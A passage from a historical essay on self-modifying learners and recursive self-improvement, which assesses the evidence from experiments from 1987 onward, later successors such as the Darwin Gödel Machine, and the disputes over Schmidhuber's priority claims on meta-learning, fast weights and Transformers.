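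The first test was a choice between two levers, one that always gave a reward of 1 and one that gave none. After about 40 rounds, the best network always chose the rewarded lever. In the second test, the network had to balance a pole on a moving cart, and the best solution kept it upright for about 100 steps.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber compared both results with a control that selected networks in the same way but replaced their changes to themselves with random noise of a carefully chosen size. Random changes worked just as well with the levers, but with the pole the self-modifying networks improved faster, on average over five runs. Kirsch and Schmidhuber concluded that selection had favoured networks that were better at changing themselves. A control of this kind could have settled what the self-modifying learners of the 1990s contributed beyond SSA.

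This is the most direct evidence of benefit from any of the successors, but there is another possible explanation. The noise altered every weight independently, whereas the networks changed theirs through an operation much like the one in Irie and colleagues' design. That kind of change may suit the task better, even if the networks never got better at making it. A control that used the same operation with random patterns would help separate the two explanations.

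In a third test, the levers swapped places at random times. Only networks that received their reward as an input learned to switch levers. These networks had therefore developed their own simple way of learning, without gradient descent.

Kirsch acknowledges that these tests are minimal and that the system settled on a fixed solution instead of continuing to improve. He also leaves open whether the selection rule is a small outer learning rule. The selection rule stays fixed, but it only decides which networks run more often, and the networks produce all the changes. In that respect the system has more control over its own learning than either the 1993 network or its 2022 successor.

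Kirsch suggests that future systems could start from a large language model, which has already learned much about how people do research. In 2025 Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues took this route with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own source code while the language model inside it stays fixed. It shares the Gödel machine's aim of rewriting the way it rewrites itself, but it replaces the required proof with tests on programming problems. It also keeps an archive of earlier versions from which new ones can branch.

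### What a modern success says about the old runs

These successors support the idea behind the early work by showing that a system can rewrite the part of itself that does the rewriting and still perform well. A sceptic in 1993 could reasonably have doubted that this was possible.

The successors do not add evidence about what the old systems did. The 1993 network never ran, so there are no results to reinterpret. The arithmetic learner of 1997 did run, but it changed the probabilities of seven instructions in a single life, and it shares almost no parts with a network that was trained by gradient descent on 300 million steps of video games. Even if the new network benefits from changing how it learns, the old learner may not have.

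A rerun with the same instructions, tasks and version of SSA would be another sample from the same process, so we could learn about the original learner by adding the missing controls. The Southampton study came closest to this, but it used different tasks and had no such controls. The maze rerun by cybertronai removed the self-modification altogether.

### The move to program search and proofs

Schmidhuber himself had turned to a new method by 2002, when he introduced the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS), the program search that learned to solve the Tower of Hanoi. He explained in the paper that adaptive Levin search changed its probabilities arbitrarily, and that none of his earlier methods for learning to learn, including IS, generally made nearly optimal use of search time.

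He used "optimal" to mean that a search spends no more time on a program than the program's probability justifies, as in Levin search. OOPS comes within a small factor of that, such as 8, while IS has no comparable limit on how long it may take.

OOPS stores every solution it finds. For each new task, it spends half its time trying to extend its latest program and the other half testing new programs on all the tasks so far. Any program can call earlier solutions, copy and edit them, or change the probabilities of the instructions that will follow in its own code.

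This last ability was decisive in the Tower of Hanoi experiment. The winning program had ten instructions. The first three raised the probabilities of all the instructions in an earlier solution to an easier problem. This made the other seven much easier to find, which explains the 2,000-fold increase in the program's probability. The program solved the puzzle for every number of disks up to 30, and the 30-disk puzzle takes more than a billion moves.

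Here a program changed how the search continued, and one can calculate how much that helped. This is clearer evidence of benefit than anything from the experiments of 1994 to 1997. However, the result depended on Schmidhuber having manually made the instruction for raising probabilities more likely. It is also only one step, and there is no sign that the improved search then improved itself further.

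OOPS also gave up a requirement that Schmidhuber had considered essential in 1994, that the learner work within a single life, with no resets. It has to undo the effects of every failed program before testing the next, so its guarantee holds only where the environment can be reset, as in a simulation. OOPS therefore did not replace IS for learners that cannot reset their environment.

The Gödel machine followed in 2003 and used proofs instead of SSA's test of past reward. Kirsch says the main practical obstacle is that such proofs are hard to find, especially for a system built from neural networks.

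### Why so few people followed

Irie and colleagues wrote in 2022 that there had been "few if any practical studies" of networks that could improve themselves recursively, although researchers had proposed them since the 1990s. The record for IS is similar. To show that self-modifying policies work in practice, the Southampton study cites five earlier publications, the latest from 2002, all of which Schmidhuber or Zhao wrote or co-wrote. Schmidhuber also co-wrote the work on the 2022 network and on fitness monotonic execution.

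Schmidhuber wrote in 2020 that the broader subject, learning to learn, "became hot in the 2010s". But most researchers used a different method from the self-modifying learners of the 1990s. They trained a network by gradient descent, then kept its weights fixed while it learned new tasks through its activations. Kirsch notes that almost all such learners still depend on a human-designed outer learning rule.

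Heavy computing requirements are a plausible reason the 1993 network was neglected. Its storage requirements grew with the square of the number of connections, and even the 2022 version needed specially written code for graphics processors and ran at about half the speed of ordinary networks in the games. But computing requirements do not explain why so few people used IS. It ran on a workstation in 1994, and in Southampton most IS runs in the hard mazes took 20 to 60 hours, while DRQN took 40 to 50 days.

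IS was probably harder to adopt than most methods. A user had to design instructions for each problem, and the published papers left out some details of the instructions for sensing objects. OOPS took even more work, since it usually required a new interpreter for its programming language. Despite the obstacles, the Southampton researchers built a working version of IS.

Better alternatives are a stronger explanation for the neglect of IS in recent years. In the hard mazes, DRQN earned about 13 times as much reward as plain IS with a fixed start. But DRQN dates from 2015, so it cannot explain why people ignored IS in the late 1990s. By 2001, the recurrent networks of Younger and colleagues also offered a rival approach to learning to learn.

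The weak early results could have put people off from the start. In 1998, someone choosing a method could read that IS had solved a few small problems, but not that self-modification was the reason. Authorship and timing don't fully explain the neglect of IS. Schmidhuber published LSTM with Hochreiter in 1997, the same year as the main SSA papers, and both the Southampton researchers and Irie and colleagues used LSTM as a standard method. LSTM fitted into the gradient training that people already used, whereas IS required them to give it up.

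The most likely reasons for the limited uptake therefore seem to be weak early evidence and, later, better alternatives. This is an inference from the results, since researchers rarely publish their reasons for not using a method.

Low uptake does not mean that the method failed. A learner may improve its own learning on a small task and still be too inconvenient for anyone else to use, and researchers can become interested in a subject decades late, as they did with learning to learn. Whether the 1997 learner passed any of the four tests depends only on what happened in that run.

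Low uptake means that few outsiders checked the work. If more people had tried to reproduce the results, they might have found several inconsistent figures in the 1994 and 1997 publications sooner. Low uptake is also mild evidence against strong compounding. A learner that kept getting better at improving itself would have been valuable on almost any problem, and its inventors would have had good reason to run it for longer on later, faster computers. A small effect, useful only on carefully ordered tasks, would have been much easier to overlook.

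## Priority claims and their effect on how the work is judged

Few outsiders reran the self-modifying learners, so many readers know them mainly through Schmidhuber's later histories of AI. In those histories, he repeatedly argues that his group published many ideas for which other people became famous. Two of these disputes over credit, about who began meta-learning and who invented networks with fast weights, involve the work of 1987 to 1997.

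### Meta-learning before and after 1987

Psychologists studied learning to learn long before computer scientists did. In 1949 the American psychologist Harry Harlow used the phrase "learning to learn" to describe how monkeys improved over hundreds of small puzzles. In each puzzle, food always lay under the same one of two objects. The monkeys were slow at first, but after a few hundred puzzles they usually needed only one try to learn which object to choose, even when both objects were new.

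By the mid-1980s, some programs could change part of how they learned. Paul Utgoff's program STABB learned concepts from examples and described them in a limited vocabulary. When no description in that vocabulary fitted the examples, STABB added a new term, which shifted its own inductive bias. Lenat's EURISKO went further, because it used heuristics to find new heuristics and could apply them to one another. There is a good case that it passed the access and use tests by 1983, four years before Schmidhuber's thesis.

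In the abstract of his thesis, Schmidhuber credited EURISKO and Haase's discovery program CYRANO as one source of his ideas. The thesis added a hierarchy of learners with no set limit on its height, and a second design in which the agents could learn credit assignment itself.

In 1990 Yoshua Bengio, Samy Bengio and Jocelyn Cloutier wrote the rule for changing a connection as a formula with adjustable parameters, then used an optimizer to search for values that made a network learn well. The network cannot alter the resulting rule, so it fails the access test. But the method reduced the search for a learning rule to an optimization problem with relatively few unknowns.

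In 2001, Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell used gradient descent to train LSTM networks to learn new functions. In his 2017 slides, Schmidhuber credits Hochreiter with a network that learned an algorithm for learning quadratic functions, and says the algorithm was faster than backpropagation, the usual method of training networks.

Later authors divide the credit differently. *Convolutional Conditional Neural Processes* (2024) credits Schmidhuber with first proposing the idea in 1987, and Bengio and colleagues with writing the learning rule as an adjustable formula. It attributes the now standard use of gradient descent to the two 2001 papers by Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell, though it traces a mention of the idea to Schmidhuber in 1991. It also credits a 1998 book on learning to learn, by Thrun and colleagues, with firmly establishing the field. *Hebbian and Gradient-based Plasticity Enables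 Robust Memory and Rapid Learning in RNNs* (2023) cites Schmidhuber and colleagues (1997) and Bengio and colleagues (2013) together. The second date apparently belongs to a reprint of work from the early 1990s, so these citations don't show who came first.

The first of these accounts is reasonable if "the idea" means a design for a machine that improves its own learning strategy at every level, but too generous if it means any program that changes how it learns, because EURISKO did that earlier. Schmidhuber's strongest claim is therefore narrow. His thesis seems to be the first work that is mainly about open-ended learning to learn and proposes designs for it.

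### Fast weights from 1981 to 2016

The second dispute is about two different ideas. One is that some connections in a network should change quickly while it runs, and the other is that the network should learn how to change them.

Schmidhuber did not originate the first idea and has not claimed to. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) traces discussion of changeable connections back to McCulloch and Pitts in 1943. In 1981 Christoph von der Malsburg proposed that a connection's effective strength should be the product of a slow weight and a fast one. Jerome Feldman's "dynamic connections" of 1982 expressed the same general idea, according to *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021). In 1987 Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut added a fast weight to a slow one and trained both by gradient descent at different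 learning rates.

Irie and Gershman write that none of these works proposed a method for learning how the fast weights should change. In Hinton and Plaut's network, for example, the fast weights followed the gradient at a higher rate. Schmidhuber proposed such a method in his report of March 1991, using a slow network that learns by gradient descent how to change the weights of a second network. The journal version, *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories*, reports two experiments in which the system had to handle unknown time delays.

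Schmidhuber was careful about credit here too. *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links* (1991) begins by saying that others had argued for such links, and its stated contribution is a method of training a system to use them.

Schmidhuber complicated even this narrower claim in a footnote to his 1993 paper on the self-referential weight matrix, where he wrote that earlier papers had shown how one network may learn to make lasting changes to the weights of another. He cited his own 1992 article and a paper that Knut Möller and Sebastian Thrun had published in November 1990, four months before his report. He added that those papers dealt with "quite different contexts" and that neither system was self-referential. Irie and Gershman's historical note leaves out Möller and Thrun. The most defensible claim is that Schmidhuber was the first to train a network by gradient descent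 to control fast weights as a short-term memory. Irie has written several papers with Schmidhuber, so his support for the claim is not fully independent.

In *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016) credited Hinton and Plaut with suggesting that fast weights could allow true recursion in a network, and Schmidhuber (1993) with pointing out that backpropagation could train such a system end to end. They added that neither paper "actually implemented this method of achieving recursion".

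Their own network used a fixed rule for the fast weights. At each step it multiplied them by 0.95, then added half the product of each pair of hidden activations. Gradient descent trained only the slow weights. In one test, the network read a string of letters, each followed by a digit, and then had to give the digit paired with one of them. With 20 recurrent units, it was wrong 1.8 percent of the time, compared with 60.8 percent for an LSTM of the same size. With 100 units, neither made any errors.

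Schmidhuber's slides of January 2017 call the 2016 paper by Ba and colleagues "similar" to his 1993 work on giving a network of a given size many more variables that change quickly. Irie and Gershman broadly agree, describing the 2016 network as a special case of the 1993 design. Ba and colleagues acknowledged Schmidhuber's priority and showed on several tasks that a simple version of the design worked well.

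Even if every historian accepted Schmidhuber's claim about fast weights, this would not show that any learner of the 1990s improved its own learning. The fast-weight system's slow network cannot change itself while it runs. In slides from 2017, Schmidhuber wrote that the system "Looks a bit like supervised L2L but is not yet", where L2L stands for learning to learn.

### The "first kind of Transformer"

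In June 2026 Schmidhuber made a more ambitious version of the fast-weight claim. *Munich 1991* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2026) lists his report of 26 March 1991 as "the first kind of Transformer", the type of network behind ChatGPT and other large language models. David Ha works at Sakana AI, which researches recursive self-improvement.

The claim has a mathematical basis. The attention layer of a Transformer stores two lists of numbers for each word it has read, a key k and a value v. To process a new word, it compares a query q with every key and adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match well. An ordinary Transformer first applies a function called softmax, which exaggerates the differences between good and poor matches. Without softmax, the layer's output can be written in two ways:

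Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ · q) = (Σᵢ vᵢ ⊗ kᵢ) q

The sum on the right is a single matrix, and each new word adds another product, v ⊗ k, to it. Irie and Gershman show that one of Schmidhuber's fast-weight systems updates its memory in this way, apart from a minor difference in how it processes keys and queries. They attribute that version to his 1992 article. Schmidhuber had mentioned such products under the year 1993 in his 2020 post on metalearning, but a version in the 1991 report would justify the earlier date. *Five Months in Munich*, akmaier's newsletter commentary on the 2026 essay, says that the report contained one.

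The equivalence does not extend to the whole Transformer. Softmax lets the layer pick out one item from a very long list, and Irie and Gershman report that the basic linear version performs much worse in practice. Akmaier adds that the 2017 Transformer paper combined attention with several other components and a training method that suited current hardware.

Arguments from mathematical equivalence can also give priority to earlier work than the people making them intend. According to Irie and Gershman, the equation above is essentially a derivation that Aizerman and colleagues published in 1964 for another kind of learning machine. Storing pairs by adding up products also matches a form of memory that Teuvo Kohonen described in 1972. Neither Aizerman's group nor Kohonen made the first Transformer in any ordinary sense. Schmidhuber added a network that learned which keys and values to store,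 and that is a better reason to credit him than the equation alone.

### How the 1987 thesis became "First concrete RSI"

The papers of the 1990s also made narrow claims to priority. The abstract of the 1993 paper calls its network the first "introspective" one with "explicit potential control over all of its own adaptive parameters". The word "potential" is accurate, since nobody had trained the network, and none of the earlier works discussed here contradicts the claim.

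Later descriptions of the same work use stronger terms:

| Work | Description at the time | Description in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Thesis, 1987 | results do not show concrete cases of self-reference | "First concrete RSI" |
| Self-referential network, 1993 | "thought experiment" | "Supervised gradient-based RSI" |
| Incremental self-improvement, 1994 | "incremental self-improvement paradigm" | one of "My concrete algorithms for RSI" |
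| Keys and doors, 1996–1997 | task solved "solely by self-modifications" | "Through recursive self-modifications only" |

The January 2017 slides show the first change especially clearly. The main text calls the thesis the "first concrete design of recursively self-improving AI", but the list of references shortens this to "First concrete RSI". Without "design", the phrase seems to describe a machine that improved itself. The January list gave the 1993 paper no such label, but the slides from later in 2017 added one, although the paper contains no experiments.

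The last row matters more because that experiment produced data. Its learners modified themselves, and trials became 60 times shorter. Calling this "recursive" self-improvement implies that the learners also became better at modifying themselves, which the experiment did not measure.

The 2020 post is more cautious in places. It introduces the thesis as Schmidhuber's "first publication on metalearning", and says only that the framework he defines would "allow for" recursive self-improvement. But it says that the success-story algorithm "forces" self-modifying policies "to come up with better and better self-modification algorithms". The 1997 proof does not support this last claim, because it is only about rates of reward.

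By 2026 the label had become part of standard introductions to Schmidhuber. The speaker biography in ICLR's *Invited Talk # 1* (2026), for a workshop in April, says that his group "established the field" of mathematically rigorous universal AI and recursive self-improvement, and dates this work from 1987. The Munich essay is more restrained, and lists "meta learning & recursive self-improvement (since 1987)" among the techniques he and his colleagues had started working on. Schlak similarly wrote in *Der Spiegel* that Schmidhuber had researched the subject for more than three decades, and also wrote that no AI could yet create a complete, improved copy of itself.

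There is a reasonable case for using the newer term. Historians routinely apply modern names to older work, and a reader searching for "recursive self-improvement" would otherwise miss papers that say "incremental self-improvement". The goal in the 1994 report was also a system that would improve the way it improves. If the term refers to a type of design, as in Schmidhuber's 2020 definition, it fits the 1994 learner quite well.

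But most readers will take "self-improvement" to mean that something improved, so the relabelling differs from the claim about Transformers. A Transformer layer is a formula, so anyone can compare two formulas and see that they match. Recursive self-improvement, as most people now use the term, is something a system does over time, and comparing designs cannot establish that it happened.

### A history written by a participant

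Schmidhuber is open about his stake in these disputes. In the disclaimer to *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022), he quotes the objection that "you are part of history not a historian". He replies that he seems to know more about the history of deep learning than others and has a duty to record it, even if this appears to be a conflict of interest. He leaves it to future historians to correct any bias.

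The best argument for Schmidhuber's histories is that readers can check their specific claims. They give dates, report numbers and references, and many of the people they credit had no connection with his group. In the 2022 history, he attributes the first working deep learning to Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa in 1965, and modern backpropagation to Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970. He also notes that Shun-Ichi Amari published a learning network in 1972, ten years before the paper most people name it after. Many researchers would know less about this work without his persistence.

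Schmidhuber applies the same standard to others' work as to his own. His 2022 history calls the method of least squares, which Legendre published in 1805, a linear neural network because the mathematics is identical. Calling his 1991 system a kind of Transformer is consistent with that.

Schmidhuber has also invited corrections. He describes *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013) as an experiment in open online peer review and says that its revisions included many suggestions from experts.

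Some of Schmidhuber's complaints are about citations rather than broad ideas. In *Deep Learning*, a history he has updated several times, Schmidhuber (2019) says that Hochreiter's 1991 thesis explained why gradients vanish or explode in deep networks, and that other researchers published essentially the same results in 1994. He writes that the 1994 paper's first author went on citing only that paper, even after publishing jointly with Hochreiter. Anyone can check this in the reference lists. If it is correct, the omission was unfair to Hochreiter, whatever one thinks of Schmidhuber's other claims.

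Schmidhuber's critics also have a good case. Akmaier argues that publishing an idea in a technical report is different from making it work reliably on a large scale. He also points out that computing was far more expensive in 1991, so many demonstrations that now look easy were then out of reach. He adopts a rule, which he attributes to Schmidhuber himself, that the inventor of a method deserves credit for inventing it and the popularizer for popularizing it. The rule is fair, but it leaves out whoever first showed that the method works, and that contribution matters most for the self-modifying learners.

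In his preface to the Munich essay, Ha writes that "virtually every core building block" of modern language models appeared within a few months of 1991, all from Schmidhuber's group. Schmidhuber's own 2022 history contradicts this. Language models learn by stochastic gradient descent and backpropagation, which he dates to other researchers' work of 1951 and 1970. The timeline after the preface is more specific, but a reader who stops at the preface will come away with a claim the evidence doesn't support.

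### How the disputes affect judgements of the work

The priority claims can make the old work look stronger than it was, because a reader who learns that Schmidhuber described something first may assume that it also worked. The project page of a 2026 rerun contains this mistake about the 1993 network, and the survey by Ren and colleagues could easily lead readers to make it. Neither case proves that the priority claims caused the confusion, but a label such as "Supervised gradient-based RSI" makes such confusion more likely because it doesn't show that the network existed only on paper.

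Schmidhuber's reputation can also count against the work. *SchmidhubAI* (Smith and Egger, 2026), a parody written for the joke-research venue SIGBOVIK, presents a system that reads any AI paper and identifies which of its ideas Schmidhuber published first. The system is instructed to accept any connection that someone could plausibly argue for. Its "Schmidhuber Score" is the average strength of the matches, multiplied by a factor between 1.3 and 1.8 and capped at 1. Eleven papers, including one Schmidhuber co-wrote and the parody itself, score 0.897 on average.

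The parody is evidence only of his reputation. It shows that two computer scientists expected their readers to recognize his priority claims without much explanation. They do not dismiss his work, and they end by saying that he has made "genuine, profound, and wide-ranging contributions" to AI.

Some researchers may have found the claims so irritating that they never read the papers, but none of the documents discussed here records a case of this.

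Anyone who skips the papers for this reason will misjudge them, because they make weaker claims than the later summaries. The 1993 paper's abstract lists the network's main disadvantages, and the 1997 paper states that its main plot gives only a vague idea of how the learner used self-modification. Much of a sceptic's case against "First concrete RSI" is in the papers themselves.

The public disputes also draw attention to other subjects, mainly Transformers, generative adversarial networks and deep learning in general. Readers' views of Schmidhuber's claims on those subjects may affect how much they trust him on self-improvement. But whether he is right about attention in 1991 has no bearing on whether an arithmetic learner got better at learning in 1997.

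### Who was first, who had influence, and what was shown

Dated documents can usually settle who published first if the claim is specific enough. Schmidhuber has a strong claim to the first network that could in principle change all of its own weights, and a good claim to the first gradient-trained control of fast weights as a memory. His claim to the first concrete design for recursive self-improvement is weaker because EURISKO came earlier. It depends on whether a "design" must include open-ended levels of improvement, which EURISKO did not set out as explicitly as his thesis did.

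Influence needs different evidence, because two groups can arrive at the same idea independently. Katharopoulos and colleagues, for example, published the linear Transformer in 2020, and Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber pointed out its full connection with fast weights a year later. The matching equations don't show that the earlier work led to the later. Testimony from later researchers is better evidence. Ha writes that Schmidhuber's work has deeply shaped his thinking, including the research on recursive self-improvement at Sakana AI. The Darwin Gödel Machine took its name and general aim from the Gödel machine of 2003. These links show influence on current work, mostly through the general idea and the later Gödel machine, but they provide little evidence that anyone built on the program that learned arithmetic in 1997.

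Experiments show what a system did; its publication date and its admirers do not. The papers with the strongest claims to priority often report the least experimental evidence. The learners of 1994 to 1997 came later, so their claim to priority is weaker, but others can examine their published results.
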